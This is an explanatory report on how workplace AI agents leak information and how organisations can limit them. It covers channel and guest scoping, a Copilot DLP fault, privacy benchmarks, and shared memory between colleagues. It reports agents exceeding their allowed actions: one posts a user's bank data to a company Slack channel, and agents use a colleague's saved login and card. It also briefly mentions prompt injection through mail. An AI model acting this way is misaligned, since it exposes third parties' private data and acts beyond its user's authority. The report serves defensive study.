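Administrators can also block channels by name. Claude will not read or respond in a channel whose name matches a blocked pattern, even if someone invites it, but Anthropic warns against relying on this alone in some setups that span several workspaces. One of Anthropic's example patterns, `*-confidential-*`, would match "acme-confidential-pricing" but not "hr-confidential", which has no hyphen after "confidential". Name patterns also can't detect sensitive conversations in channels with unrelated names, such as "lunch".

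The list of channels also tends to grow, because about once a week Claude messages the person who connected the workspace to suggest more public channels it could join. Someone needs to review the list from time to time and remove channels.

### Keeping guests out

A guest is someone from outside the company, such as a contractor or client, who is admitted to some of its channels. By default, Claude Tag doesn't answer in channels that include guests. This keeps a client from seeing an answer drawn from internal discussions when an employee asks a question in a shared channel.

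An administrator can relax the rule to "Channel only". Claude then loses the workspace notes and the tools and instructions it would inherit from the rest of the organisation, but keeps anything attached directly to that channel, including the channel's own notes. A guest can ask Claude what those notes say and have it change them. If the team invited someone from Acme into its private channel in February, that guest could ask about a note written in January, when only colleagues were present. Anthropic tells administrators to check a channel's memory files before sharing the channel with another company.

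Even the strict setting treats all employees alike, so it doesn't stop a colleague from another department from joining the channel and asking why Dana is away.

### Labels and blocking rules

Access through accounts and channel grants depends on who is asking and where an item is stored. A sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", is attached to the email or document itself by a person or an automatic process. Data loss prevention (DLP) rules automatically block labelled content from certain uses. In Microsoft 365, an organisation can set a DLP rule that stops Copilot from processing anything labelled Confidential, even when the user is allowed to open it.

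Office 365 IT Pros tested such a rule by sending a labelled email about a fictitious Project Bunny and asking Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. This is the intended behaviour, but it confirms that a confidential email about Project Bunny exists. If someone asked "is Dana ill?", the same kind of reply would suggest that there is a confidential email about Dana's health.

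Labels protect only what somebody has labelled. People are more likely to label contracts and merger plans than a two-line email about holiday cover that mentions surgery. The rule in the Project Bunny test covered email, Office files and PDFs, so it would not have applied to the team lead's chat message about Dana.

### The Copilot fault of early 2026

Blocking rules can also fail. On 21 January 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, despite rules that should have excluded them. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324. In an advisory dated 3 February, it blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders, including the inbox, seem to have been unaffected.

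Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February. The rollout was still under way across its servers on 10 February, and the company expected to finish by 24 February. For some customers, the fault therefore lasted at least 20 days after the first reports, and perhaps nearly five weeks. It may also have begun before those reports. When Office 365 IT Pros updated its article on 19 February, it was still asking whether the error had always been there or a later change had introduced it. It also said that checking Sent Items looked like an easy test to run before release, since confidential messages obviously end up there.

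*Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reports Microsoft's defence that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see", but points out that the behaviour still departed from Copilot's intended design.

The statement deserves some weight. Nothing in it or in the advisory suggests that one employee saw another's mailbox, and people's own drafts are the least worrying thing an assistant could read back to them. But the statement only addresses which people could see the emails, and permissions already controlled that. Organisations added the rule to keep the content away from Copilot even when the user had access, and for several weeks it failed.

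Sent mail can also include what other people wrote. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) notes that the exposed threads presumably included incoming messages. If Dana had written to the team lead about a diagnosis and the lead had replied under a confidential label, the lead's sent copy could have contained Dana's words. A summary of that thread, pasted into a planning document, might carry no label. A customer would also want to know what remained in chat histories and saved memories, because fixing a filter doesn't delete what already passed through it.

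Any organisation that uses these rules should test them by placing a labelled message in every folder, and repeat the test after major updates. Where a leak would be serious, it should also keep the material somewhere the agent can't access, so that one coding error isn't enough to expose it.

### Personal agents connected to work accounts

All of these controls depend on the organisation knowing which agents it has. In *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, Heaton (2026) describes how an employee can connect a personal agent by clicking "Allow" on a screen that requests access to mail, calendar and files. Heaton writes that nothing stops this in most Microsoft 365 setups.

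Connecting an agent has become very easy. In *OpenClaw Power, MacBook Simplicity*, McAteer (2026) reviewed Grok Bot, a set of personal agents from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. McAteer used a browser login to connect it to the customer-support service Freshdesk through a work account, and it then checked for new support tickets every fifteen minutes. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, spread rapidly after its release in November 2025, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

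It is hard to say how many employees have given an agent standing access to a mailbox. According to an August 2025 headline on Fortune's *Chatbots* page, workers at 90% of companies use chatbots, and most of them hide it from IT. The 90% is a share of companies, not workers, and using a chatbot is a much smaller step than giving an agent that access.

In October 2026, Business Insider reported that Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, had set up a personal "CFO" agent in Grok Bot to produce a monthly report on his own bank accounts. The agent had read-only access, and Mac wanted the report sent only to him, in "My Personal Exec Team", a chat he shared with his agents. On its first monthly run, the agent posted the report to the "Exec-team" channel in his company's Slack. Mac's head of product messaged him, assuming he had meant to post the company's balance.

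The post contained Mac's personal balance, his savings and the month's largest expenses. Tangermann (2026), in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*, adds that it went out under Mac's name and itemised work on a home gym, including the septic tank drains. When Mac confronted the agent, it apologised and offered to delete the message if it was still up.

The agent chose the wrong destination because the names were similar. It could post there because Mac had connected his work Slack to one of his agents and, according to Heaton, all of them shared the same connections. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, likewise attributes the leak to agents sharing one cloud computer. SpaceXAI had advertised the shared computer in *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) as a way to keep jobs running while the user is away.

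This is one person's account of one mistake, so we can't infer from it how often such mistakes happen. Read-only access stopped the agent from moving Mac's money, but the agent could still write what it had read somewhere else. An organisation that decides what an agent may read therefore also has to decide where it may write. Giving the finance agent its own connections, with no access to Slack, would have prevented the post. Mac instead disconnected everything, including Google, calendars, banking and payments.

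For an employer, the greater danger is that a personal agent takes work information somewhere private. Administrators can and should require approval before a new app connects to company mail. But SpaceXAI says its agents can also sign in to websites as a user would, which an approval list for apps may not catch. TechRadar reports that the European Parliament banned AI tools on staff devices, but that alone wouldn't stop an agent that signs in from a computer in the cloud. The employer probably also needs to offer an approved agent that works well enough that people don't bring their own.

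### A scope decision for Dana's team

Suppose Dana's team wants a shared agent in Slack for the three uses named earlier: directing questions about Acme, handing the account back in March, and not booking Dana into meetings in February. The team lead could begin by creating a separate channel for handovers and deadlines, so that the agent doesn't need the private team channel. The rest of the decision might look like this:

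| Source | May the shared agent read it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New handover channel | Yes | It records who has each account and until when |
| Private team channel | No | People discuss absences and each other there |
| Public channels about accounts | Yes, with search limited to channels the agent is in | Other departments ask about Acme there |
| Channel shared with Acme | No | The client could read its answers |
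| Shared renewals mailbox | Yes, through the agent's own account | Clients write there expecting the team to read it |
| Individual mailboxes | No | They mix account work with personal matters |
| Calendars | Free and busy times only | The title of an appointment can reveal an illness |
| Weekly account review | Yes, the transcript | The team makes decisions about accounts there |
| One-to-one and return-to-work meetings | No, and nobody makes a transcript | None of the three uses needs them |

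The agent may post only in the channel where someone asked the question. It may write drafts in the renewals mailbox, but a person sends them. Mail from outsiders can contain instructions aimed at the agent. OECD's *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* (2024) describes a related flaw in Slack's AI, since patched, that put private channels at risk.

Team members may still use Copilot on their own mailboxes. The lead's mailbox is more difficult because it contains Dana's emails about the leave. The lead should label those emails and confirm that the blocking rule works in Sent Items and Drafts as well as the inbox. If the organisation can't rely on staff to label such mail, it should turn Copilot off for the mailboxes of people who handle absences.

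The handover channel covers the first two uses and the calendar covers the third. For this to work, the lead has to split the original message, posting "Lee has the Acme renewal until March" in the handover channel and telling the team about Dana separately. But if the team agreed a discount for Acme in the private channel last autumn, the agent won't be able to explain it, and anyone who wants to know will have to ask Lee.

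## Relying on the model to withhold what it knows

Even careful limits on reading let some sensitive material through. The team lead's assistant can read the lead's mailbox, where one email from Dana may contain a diagnosis, a return date and a suggestion that Lee take over Acme. If the lead asks the assistant to tell Acme who will handle the renewal, the system will probably retrieve that email because it mentions Acme. Once the email is in the context, Dana's privacy depends on the model leaving the diagnosis out of its draft.

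Models often leave such details out. But in published tests every model sometimes fails to do so, and the failure rate varies a lot with the model, the recipient and the way the user phrases the request.

### How often office agents leak

In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) built the test closest to this situation. They wrote 25 task outlines by hand and generated another 100 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each outline has a sender, a recipient and a task, such as sending a colleague feedback on their code. The 125 outlines are split evenly among five directions of communication: upward to a superior, downward to staff, lateral between peers, diagonal across the organisation, and external.

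For each task, the agent searches simulated email, chat, calendars and meeting notes. These contain four essential entries, which the recipient needs, and four sensitive ones, which the recipient shouldn't see. The sensitive entries are on the same topic, so an ordinary search finds them too. In a negotiation, for example, one might be the price at which the sender would walk away. The agent then writes its message, and another model, GPT-5.2, checks which entries it disclosed. Fu and colleagues report three measures:

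- leakage, the share of the sensitive entries that the message discloses
- violation, whether the message discloses any sensitive entry at all, reported as the share of cases in which it does
- conveyance, the share of the essential entries that the message includes

Leakage can be low even when the violation rate is high. Suppose the lead's assistant writes ten handover emails, each time with four essential and four sensitive facts in its context. Three of the emails disclose one sensitive fact each, and the other seven disclose none. Leakage is 7.5%, because the assistant disclosed 3 of 40 sensitive facts, but the violation rate is 30%, because 3 of the 10 emails contain a disclosure. The violation rate is the better guide for Dana, because a single email containing the diagnosis is enough to cause harm.

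| Model | Leakage | Violation | Conveyance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 21.3% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.1% | 25.9% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5 | 11.2% | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 14.6% | 31.1% | 96.2% |
| o3 | 13.4% | 32.2% | 92.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 22.0% | 42.6% | 87.7% |
| Grok-3 | 26.7% | 50.9% | 95.0% |

(The paper's appendix lists Grok-4 instead of Grok-3, so it isn't clear which of them produced the worst figures.)

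DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest violations but left out nearly half of what recipients needed. Models that conveyed more also tended to leak more, with a moderate correlation of 0.40 across models and directions. DeepSeek-R1, which is low on both measures, probably accounts for some of that correlation. However, when GPT-4.1 wrote to outsiders, it conveyed 99.5% of the essential entries and committed violations in only 8.3% of cases.

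Models leaked more in messages to superiors than in messages to staff. GPT-5's violation rates were 36% and 24%, and Grok-3's were 64% and 32%. With about 25 cases for each of these two groups, a single case moves one model's rate by about four points, but the difference is statistically significant across the models. Messages to outsiders generally leaked less than messages within the company. An email to Acme may therefore carry less risk than a status report to the lead's own boss, though an employee would be less likely to check the report for Dana's sake.

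### Fuller mailboxes and insistent users

Real searches often return more than eight relevant items. When Fu and colleagues raised the number of entries of each kind from 1 to 12, GPT-5's violations rose steadily and its conveyance fell. Leakage also fell, mostly because its denominator grew. One disclosed entry is 25% of four entries but only 8% of twelve. Longer entries increased all three measures because they gave the model more useful detail and more sensitive detail.

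Leakage and violations also rose substantially when users asked GPT-5 for a thorough, concrete message. When users also listed specific material to draw on, the violation rate nearly doubled from its baseline, and GPT-5 conveyed less of the essential information.

The second result is hard to interpret. In the paper's example, a manager instructs the agent to tell an employee that the manager may delay their promotion, and to refer to an HR case. An agent that complies is following instructions, and some employers would want it to. The plain request to be thorough is more worrying, because people ask for "all the relevant background" every day without meaning to release anything confidential.

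### Small risks over many messages

An assistant that rarely leaks in any one message can still reveal a lot over a year. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, measures how these leaks accumulate. It has ten invented people, with an average of 147 personal facts and 45 tasks each. In each task, the model writes to a recipient such as a loan officer, doctor, landlord or employer. It receives all of the person's facts every time, in the format that ChatGPT used for memories in September 2025. The same fact may be necessary for one recipient and inappropriate to share with another.

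The researchers ran every task five times and counted a fact as violated if the model revealed it even once in a task where it should have withheld it. Among facts that the model should withhold in at least one task, the violation rate ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B, with GPT-5 at 25.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 44.4%. All the models conveyed only about half of what the recipients needed.

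GPT-5's figure was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40, with one run of each. It reached 25.1% only when the researchers counted all five runs. Much of this growth comes from giving the model more chances to reveal a fact. If a model has a chance *p* of revealing a fact on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of revealing the fact at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.1%, that is about 4% after 40 attempts and 18% after 200.

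The measure can only go up with use, so the rise doesn't mean that GPT-5 became more likely to leak information. The five-run figure also overstates what recipients would see if a person generates several drafts and sends one. But it does show that an organisation can't conclude an assistant is safe from one leak-free answer, because the same prompt may produce a leak the next time.

Mireshghallah and colleagues also found that models tended to pick the right subject but not the right details within it. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it shared 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed, but also revealed 14.3% of those it should have withheld. A manager who needs Dana's return date may likewise get the diagnosis, because both are about the absence. Violations also rose steadily as the memory held more personal facts.

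### Facts that are harmless apart

An assistant can sometimes work out a secret that no single stored item contains. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. In a later session, a public directory shows that the code belongs to a counselling programme at a named clinic. Together, the three facts reveal that the user is attending counselling there on that date. An assistant asked for a packing list for the appointment might mention this, although the list doesn't require it.

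The MemJoin benchmark has 288 invented cases of this kind. Six memory systems each processed the sessions in order, wrote their own notes, and later retrieved up to five of them for an ordinary task. The same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote all the answers, with a short instruction not to volunteer private facts. A case counted as a disclosure only if at least two of three answers stated the person, service, place and date that made up the secret. The systems disclosed the secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, compared with 22.9% when the model received the full conversations and zero when it received no history.

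The model disclosed the secret less often with the memory systems than with the full history, partly because the systems lost information. LangMem had the lowest disclosure rate, but the service, place and date all reached the model in only 60% of its trials. A-Mem's retrieved notes always contained all three, and it had the highest rate of the memory systems. In 15 of the 40 cases where the model disclosed the secret with A-Mem, it had not done so when given the original conversations, so rewriting and selecting the notes can sometimes make a connection easier to state.

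Names and codes that recur across notes help the model connect the notes. In a test on 207 cases, Yang and colleagues replaced these names and codes with a different label in each clause. The service, place and date stayed visible, but disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% for A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% for another system, MemGPT. A filter that checks each note for sensitive words would therefore miss much of this risk.

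An assistant can also bring up a stored fact that has nothing to do with the request. Pulipaka and colleagues found a median failure rate of 53% on PersistBench, with a range from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. They counted a case as failed if any of three answers failed. They also tested whether models used stored facts that were relevant. GPT-4o failed only 13% of the cases with irrelevant facts, but it also failed to make full use of relevant facts in 53% of the cases that called for them. Claude Opus 4.5 did well on both tests, with failure rates of 18% and 2%, so a model can withhold irrelevant facts and still use relevant ones.

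In PersistBench, the answer goes back to the person the memories are about, so a failure distorts the answer. It discloses the memories only if the user forwards the answer or the agent sends it to someone else.

### What invented cases can't show

Employers can use these benchmarks to compare models, but not to predict how many real messages will leak sensitive information. CI-Work puts four sensitive entries into every case, but not every real request will retrieve sensitive entries. If one request in twenty did, and the model disclosed some of what it retrieved 27.8% of the time, as GPT-5 did, about 1.4% of all messages would contain a disclosure. The one in twenty is a guess, and each organisation would have to measure its own figure.

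Models also decided most of what counted as sensitive. For CI-Work, three employees of a company reviewed 25 of the cases and agreed with the labels between 82.5% and 95% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. CIMemories had GPT-5 judge each fact from the viewpoint of three attitudes to privacy and kept only the facts on which all three agreed. This left only clear cases and probably excluded questions such as whether a teammate may know that Dana's leave is medical, which are the sort an office agent will face most often.

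Models also graded the answers. In CI-Work, the grader matched the majority of the human reviewers 88% of the time, and 38 of its 43 errors were missed disclosures, so the true leakage rates are probably somewhat higher. Yang and colleagues used three models as judges but have not yet had people check the answers systematically. No grader can determine whether the recipient already knew the information or whether Dana would have minded sharing it.

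Most of the models tested are also older than those now on sale. CI-Work's newest OpenAI model was GPT-5, and MemJoin's answers came from small open models. No published result on these benchmarks seems to cover the leading models of late 2026. Those models may well do better, since GPT-5.2 far outperformed GPT-4o on PersistBench. But Gemini 3 Pro, also a recent model at the time, failed 59.5% of the same cases, so a buyer can't assume that a newer model will reliably withhold information.

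*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) provides the most recent evidence on finished products. It audited five commercial agents in June and July 2026 using invented users. In a proof of concept where Gemini could send email, stored personal details reached outside recipients at a rate of 31.9%. The test appears to have used adversarial content from outside, so it doesn't measure ordinary use, but it shows that a current product with its own safeguards can still send remembered details to the wrong person.

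### Instructions and reasoning

Yang and colleagues tried five remedies on the same cases, which makes their costs easy to compare. These are the results for A-Mem:

| Remedy | Cases with disclosure | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| A fuller privacy instruction | 13.9% → 13.2% | 20.2% → 20.2% |
| Masking or generalising personal details | 13.9% → 0% | 20.2% → 5.2% |
| Replacing names and codes shared between notes | 13.9% → 5.6% | 20.2% → 19.2% |
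| Retrieving only one note | 13.9% → 0% | 20.1% → 13.2% |
| A second model that checks the draft | 13.9% → 0% | 20.1% → 27.8% |

The model completed only about a fifth of the tasks to begin with, so these figures may not carry over to stronger models.

Telling the model to withhold information is the easiest remedy and the one most organisations will try first. It made no clear difference for A-Mem. For MemGPT it cut disclosure from 11.1% to 5.9%, but the model declined all or part of the request nearly twice as often. In CI-Work, telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information lowered violations from 27.8% to 21.3%, but also lowered conveyance of useful content from 93.0% to 81.0%. A longer prompt told it to consider the sender's and recipient's roles and whether each item was appropriate. With that prompt, conveyance was 84.9% and violations were 22.1%. Mireshghallah and colleagues found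 that models given privacy instructions tended to share everything or nothing.

These were general instructions that left the model to work out what was sensitive. The lead could give a more specific instruction, such as "In emails to Acme, give the new contact's name and say nothing about anyone's absence." This requires much less judgement from the model, but someone has to foresee the situation and write the rule.

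More reasoning doesn't reliably help. In CI-Work, raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high only slightly reduced its leakage and violations. On PersistBench, the reasoning version of Kimi-K2 failed less often than the ordinary one (49.5% against 61.5%), but the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B failed more often (91% against 76%). Fu and colleagues suggest that models learn to reason mostly about finishing the task and little about privacy. Larger models don't reliably help either. In CI-Work, the larger versions of GPT-4.1 conveyed more and leaked more, perhaps because the smaller ones overlooked sensitive details in long documents.

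Checking the draft with a second model does much better in the table, and for MemGPT it lowered disclosure to 0.3%. But the researchers told the checker what each task permitted, and an office would need to supply that information for every message. Completed tasks also rose, but mainly among tasks that counted leaving out personal information as part of success.

### Training a model to withhold

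A developer can instead train the model to share permitted facts and withhold forbidden ones. An earlier method, CI-RL, gives each response a single score, equal to the share of permitted facts it includes minus the share of forbidden ones. *It Takes Two* (2026) argues that a single score is too coarse to teach a model which facts belong in a response, and proposes SelfCI as an alternative.

SelfCI uses two copies of the model as teachers. One receives explanations of why the task needs the permitted facts, and the other receives explanations of why the forbidden facts should stay out. The model then learns to choose words that both teachers rate as likely. With equal weights, its target probability for each next word is proportional to the square root of the product of the two teachers' probabilities, so a word scores low if either teacher gives it a probability near zero. In the email to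 Acme, if the first teacher gives "surgery" a probability of 0.5 and the second gives it 0.001, its score is about 0.02. If both give "Lee" 0.4, its score is 0.4, so training pushes the model towards "Lee".

The researchers tested SelfCI on CIMemories with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. After 48 tasks, violations stayed below 5%, compared with about 26% for the untrained model and 21% for CI-RL. On a separate test, the trained model included necessary facts almost as often as before (64% against 66%) and kept private ones out much more often (85% against 58%), so the improvement doesn't seem to come from withholding facts indiscriminately.

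This is the largest improvement any of the training methods achieved on accumulated memory, but it carried over only partly to agents. On PrivacyLens, a benchmark in which the agent uses tools and then takes a final action, leakage fell from 56.6% to 47.1%. The training data consisted of invented cases with every fact labelled, and real mail has no such labels. The researchers also checked only final responses, so they would have missed a model that kept Dana's diagnosis out of an email but wrote it into a memory note or a tool request. An organisation that buys a finished assistant usually can't apply such training itself, but it can ask the vendor for results on tests like these.

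### Rearranging the memory

Many assistants give the model its memories as one flat list. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted the list under headings such as "Health" and "Schedule" without changing the memories themselves. They tested seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on PersistBench. The best version, which let a classifier add new headings where needed, reduced irrelevant recall in all seven models, by 8.8 percentage points on average from a baseline of 56.2%. The models also used relevant memories slightly more often.

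That is a useful gain for little effort, but the model still recalls irrelevant information in nearly half of these deliberately difficult cases. The method works best when each memory belongs clearly under one heading. Dana's message belongs under several, because the absence concerns health, scheduling and the Acme account. The test cases also had at most 16 memories each, while a workplace agent may accumulate hundreds.

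Giving the model fewer memories reduces leaks much further, but the model then more often fails to use memories it needs. When Hannoon and colleagues included only memories whose wording was similar enough to the request, irrelevant recall fell to 24.4%, but failures to use relevant memories rose from 23.3% to 71.3%. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a still stricter threshold eliminated irrelevant recall, but the models failed in 97% of the cases where memory should have helped. Filtering by similarity also doesn't account for who will receive the answer. Software that checks what the recipient is entitled to see before it calls the model would address that more directly.

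### When further training undoes discretion

A model that passes a privacy test may fail it after fine-tuning, the further training that companies often do on examples of their own work. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless examples can make a model much worse at judging what to share.

Researchers built two sets of training data from the same 3,000 office-assistant requests. In one, the assistant asked before it looked in emails or files. In the other, it used whatever seemed relevant without asking. The assistant solved the tasks equally well in both sets, and neither set contained a privacy violation. After training on the second set, models' accuracy on PrivacyLens fell by an average of 70.2% relative to the original models, and GPT-4o-mini's fell by 98.1%. The average fall on CIMemories was 15%. Models trained on the set in which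 the assistant asked first lost less than 1.5%.

Training on ordinary data had a milder effect. Customer-support conversations lowered the PrivacyLens accuracy of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini by 17% and 19%, and emotionally supportive conversations lowered it by 24% and 20%. Even code that printed its internal variables for debugging lowered accuracy by about 20%, while school mathematics problems caused almost no drop. Goel and colleagues suggest that the datasets that lowered accuracy all teach a model to treat whatever is in its context as available for use.

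A company could easily miss the change. The models trained on support and emotional conversations shifted by at most 2% on a standard test of harmful requests and did at least as well as before on a test of general knowledge. The experiments used OpenAI models up to GPT-4.1 and one small open model, so newer models may be less affected. But anyone who fine-tunes an office agent, especially on support tickets, should run a privacy test before and after.

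Removing the most damaging tenth of the emotional conversations reduced GPT-4o-mini's loss from 24.3% to 14.9%. Replacing half of the proactive office examples with ones in which the assistant asked first reduced its loss from 98.1% to 65%, which is still severe. Putting up to 256 examples of proactive help in the prompt, without further training, had no significant effect on privacy. A company that wants a more proactive assistant could therefore try examples in the prompt before paying for fine-tuning.

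## How shared memory passes information between colleagues

Relying on a model's discretion gets harder when several people share its memory. When Lee asks a question, the model may receive and use notes it wrote while working for Dana, the team lead and someone in finance. One colleague's information can then appear in another's work even if nobody attacks the system or asks an improper question.

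*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives a simple example. A student asks their lab's shared agent to remember that they will be away on Friday afternoon for a medical appointment. Later, another student asks the agent who is available on Friday. If everyone's requests share one broad context, the agent's answer can mention the appointment. This is cross-user leakage, in which information recorded from or for one person reaches another who isn't entitled to it.

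A shared note can also do harm without revealing anything private. Suppose Lee tells the agent that "last year" means the past 12 months, because Acme's contract doesn't follow the calendar. The agent saves the definition. When an analyst in finance asks how much Acme spent last year, the agent applies Lee's definition and gives a figure for the wrong period. This is contamination, in which an agent takes a fact or preference that holds for one person and wrongly applies it to another person's task.

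Permissions can stop the leak in the lab, because the second student has no right to know about the appointment. But they wouldn't help the analyst, who may be entitled to read Lee's definition. To avoid that mistake, the system has to record that the definition applies only to Lee's reports.

### Searching one pool for everyone

The most direct route for a leak is a search that ignores whose memory it is searching. If all the notes sit in one pool and the system ranks them only by relevance, a question from Lee can bring back a note that the agent wrote for Dana. Mudgal, Zhao and colleagues studied this in *MemLeak* (2026), using synthetic users. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), they found three fixes, each of which can block the leak:

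- Partition the store, so that a search for Lee never touches Dana's notes.
- Keep one store but label every note with its owner, and search only the notes whose label matches the person asking.
- Let the search run, then check the owner of each note it returns before the note enters the context.

A filter works only if every search uses it. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) reports that a memory product called AgentMemory failed a test of whether it kept users apart. According to a later bug report, one of AgentMemory's shared search functions left out the filter for which agent a memory belonged to. Checking the memories again just before they reach the model should catch an omission like this, so it's worth doing even when the search already has a filter.

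The system also needs a rule for notes with no usable label. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) proposes treating a note as private unless its label explicitly says "shared", and enforcing this centrally so that developers can't forget it when writing a new agent. The published rule keeps different agents' notes separate, but on its own it wouldn't separate the notes of two colleagues who use the same agent.

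These fixes all assume that a note has one obvious owner. The team lead wrote the message about Dana's leave, so a system might record the team lead as the owner. It would then retrieve the message whenever the team lead asked for an email to Acme. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) points out that a label with one person's name also can't separate what that person said in private from what they said in a group.

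### Merged summaries and notes saved too widely

According to the survey of memory security, a merged summary, like the earlier Acme entry built from the Dana message and a public list, needs its own check before release, covering every entry used to make it. Under a strict version, the system would show the summary only to people entitled to see all of its sources. That would protect Dana, but colleagues outside the private channel would no longer find Lee's name in the merged entry, even though it came from a public list. The system could avoid this by writing a separate entry for each audience instead of merging the two sources.

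A note can also leak because the system files it under too broad a scope. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) distinguishes four scopes for a memory in workplaces where several people use several agents: everyone, one user, one agent, or one user's work with one agent. Dana's request to receive slides in advance belongs in Dana's user scope, because every agent that helps Dana should follow it. A tip about the layout of Acme's invoices might belong in the billing agent's scope, whoever is using the agent. If the system also filed a note about Dana's medical leave there, the next person to use the billing agent could learn about the leave.

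*Who Remembers What?* sets rules under which protected personal details may stay only in their owner's user scope or in the scope for that user and one agent. The experiment plants facts in people's work, then checks for each one in the store and in the memory that other users receive. An employer could run a small version of this test by telling an agent a harmless invented fact and having a colleague ask the agent about it.

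A memory entry's scope can also widen after it is saved. When a system promotes a private entry to shared memory, a second agent can get access to information that someone collected for a different task, so both the original save and the promotion need a permission check. Claude Tag avoids one form of this problem by not writing workspace notes from private channels.

### Using a colleague's account

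An agent that remembers one colleague's login details can disclose them to another colleague or use them on that person's behalf. For example, Lee might ask the agent to change a delivery address in Acme's ordering portal. The memory holds no login for Lee, but it still holds one from when Dana ran the account. If the agent uses it, the portal will record the change as Dana's, even though Dana is on medical leave. Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it holds authority from one person and uses it for another.

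So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, measured how often this happens in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users. They separated three events: another user's login reaches the model (exposure), the agent acts with it (misuse), and the other user's account changes (harm). The chance of harm is the product of three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(exposure) × P(misuse, given exposure) × P(change, given misuse)

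In a test by So and colleagues, the system retrieved five notes for each task from a single store of 763 past logins from all users. For 84.7% of the apps a task needed, those notes included someone else's login. The figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% across 54 ways of writing and searching the notes, and only giving each user a separate store prevented this entirely.

The agents rarely acted on what they saw. DeepSeek's model used another person's account in none of 60 tasks when its notes described past sessions, and in three of 60 when they presented the logins as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30 tasks with the second kind of notes. An audit that counted only exposure would therefore have greatly overstated the danger.

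So and colleagues then built a harder case by replacing the user's own login for one app with another user's valid login, presented as the user's own record. Seven models used the wrong account in 80% to 94% of runs. DeepSeek's model did so in 31 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 10 of those, so the chance of harm was 10 in 35, or about 29%. The highest chance of harm for any model was 43%. When the memory also held the user's own login, misuse almost disappeared. Lee's situation resembles the dangerous case, where the memory holds only someone else's login, since people often cover for a colleague before they have their own accounts.

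The wording of the memory made an enormous difference, as these counts of misuse in 35 runs show:

| How the memory presented the other person's login | DeepSeek | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| As a record with no owner named | 31 | 31 |
| The same, with an instruction to use only the requester's own logins | 13 | 25 |
| With the owner's name in a tag at the end of the line | 23 | 28 |
| With the owner's name at the start of the line | 4 | 3 |
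| As a sentence beginning "Earlier session for", then the owner's name | 0 | 1 |
| With the requester wrongly named as owner at the start of the line | 32 | 30 |

So and colleagues isolated the effect of names by comparing otherwise identical sentences with and without the owner's name. Adding the name reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. The last row of the table shows how much this benefit depends on the name being correct, so the system should take the owner from the authenticated session in which it saved the note. When So and colleagues asked a language model to infer the owners of unnamed notes, it identified 69% of them, but none where the username was a phone number.

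Naming the owner in a sentence slightly lowered performance when the memory held only the user's own logins, with models completing three to five fewer tasks. Naming is a second layer of protection behind access control, according to So and colleagues, because the model still receives the other person's login.

A company could easily miss this kind of misuse. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official check of the task while using someone else's account. In one of them, it bought the requested earbuds with the other person's saved card. Most misuse in the email tasks was reading the other person's mail, which could be worse for Dana than a wrong delivery address, but the researchers' audit didn't count it as a change.

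The experiments used one simulated environment and mostly notes written from templates, so they don't show how often real agents confuse colleagues' accounts. Passwords shouldn't be in an agent's memory anyway, but the same confusion could plausibly affect an address, a calendar link or a line such as "prefers to be called after 4 p.m." if it is saved without a record of whose it is. Sharing a login makes the problem worse because the system can't tell the colleagues apart. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of earlier research, describes shared accounts that exposed one person's prompts and answers to their other users.

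### One person's rules in another person's answers

The example of Lee's "last year" comes from an experiment on contamination in *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). One user gave an agent a reasonable instruction, such as a definition, a rounding rule or a way of counting patients. Another user then asked for something related, where following that instruction would be a mistake. The researchers ran the second task with and without the first user's request in the shared memory, so they could attribute any change to that request.

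One agent answered questions about hospital records in two databases, MIMIC-III and eICU, and stored its past questions and solutions, including the code. The other worked in a simulated Slack workspace and could see everyone's full request history. The first user's instruction changed the second user's result in 59.6% of runs on MIMIC-III, 70.7% on eICU and 57.4% in Slack.

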